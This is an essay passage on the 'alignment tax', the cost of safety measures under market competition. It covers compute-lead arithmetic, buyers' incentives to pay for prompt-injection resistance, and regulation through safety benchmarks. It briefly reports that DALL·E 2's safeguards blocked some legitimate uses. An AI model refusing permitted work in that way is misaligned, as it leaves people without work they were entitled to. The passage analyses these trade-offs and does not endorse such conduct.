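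Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing a capability goal before comparing safety methods, and checking that the models' answers make sense. Otherwise a model can appear dangerous because its answers are incoherent, or safe because it is not capable enough to be useful.

### When competition punishes a small cost

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that even a 10% performance tax may be prohibitive where customers can easily switch suppliers. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with safeguards that blocked some legitimate uses, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer safeguards and became more widely used. The products also differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not be why DALL·E 2 was used less.

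Whether an alignment tax matters also depends on how far ahead the developer is. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. A developer whose safe model needs 10% more computation is then about a month behind, and one whose safe model needs twice as much is about seven and a half months behind. A company with a six-month lead would still be ahead after the first delay, but not after the second.

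The alignment tax matters less for AI that does alignment research, because nobody has to sell that system in a competitive market. If the research would normally cost 1% of a new model's development budget, a tax of 1,000% raises this to only 11%, which a developer might well accept.

Buyers will pay for safety when they benefit from it themselves. A company whose AI assistant reads its email has good reason to pay for resistance to prompt injection, because a successful attack could expose its secrets. It has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help build a biological weapon, since most of the victims would be strangers. Buyers are therefore likely to pay for some kinds of robustness and neglect others, even if both cost the same. They may also undervalue protection against failures too rare for them to notice.

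Regulation can require every developer in a country to protect strangers, which removes the disadvantage of doing so against domestic rivals but not foreign ones. Regulation also needs a measure of safety that developers can't meet without making their models safer. If a law required a minimum score on TruthfulQA, companies could comply largely by making their models more capable. Tests that use new attacks on released models would be harder to pass that way, but regulators would have to keep paying skilled people to invent the attacks.
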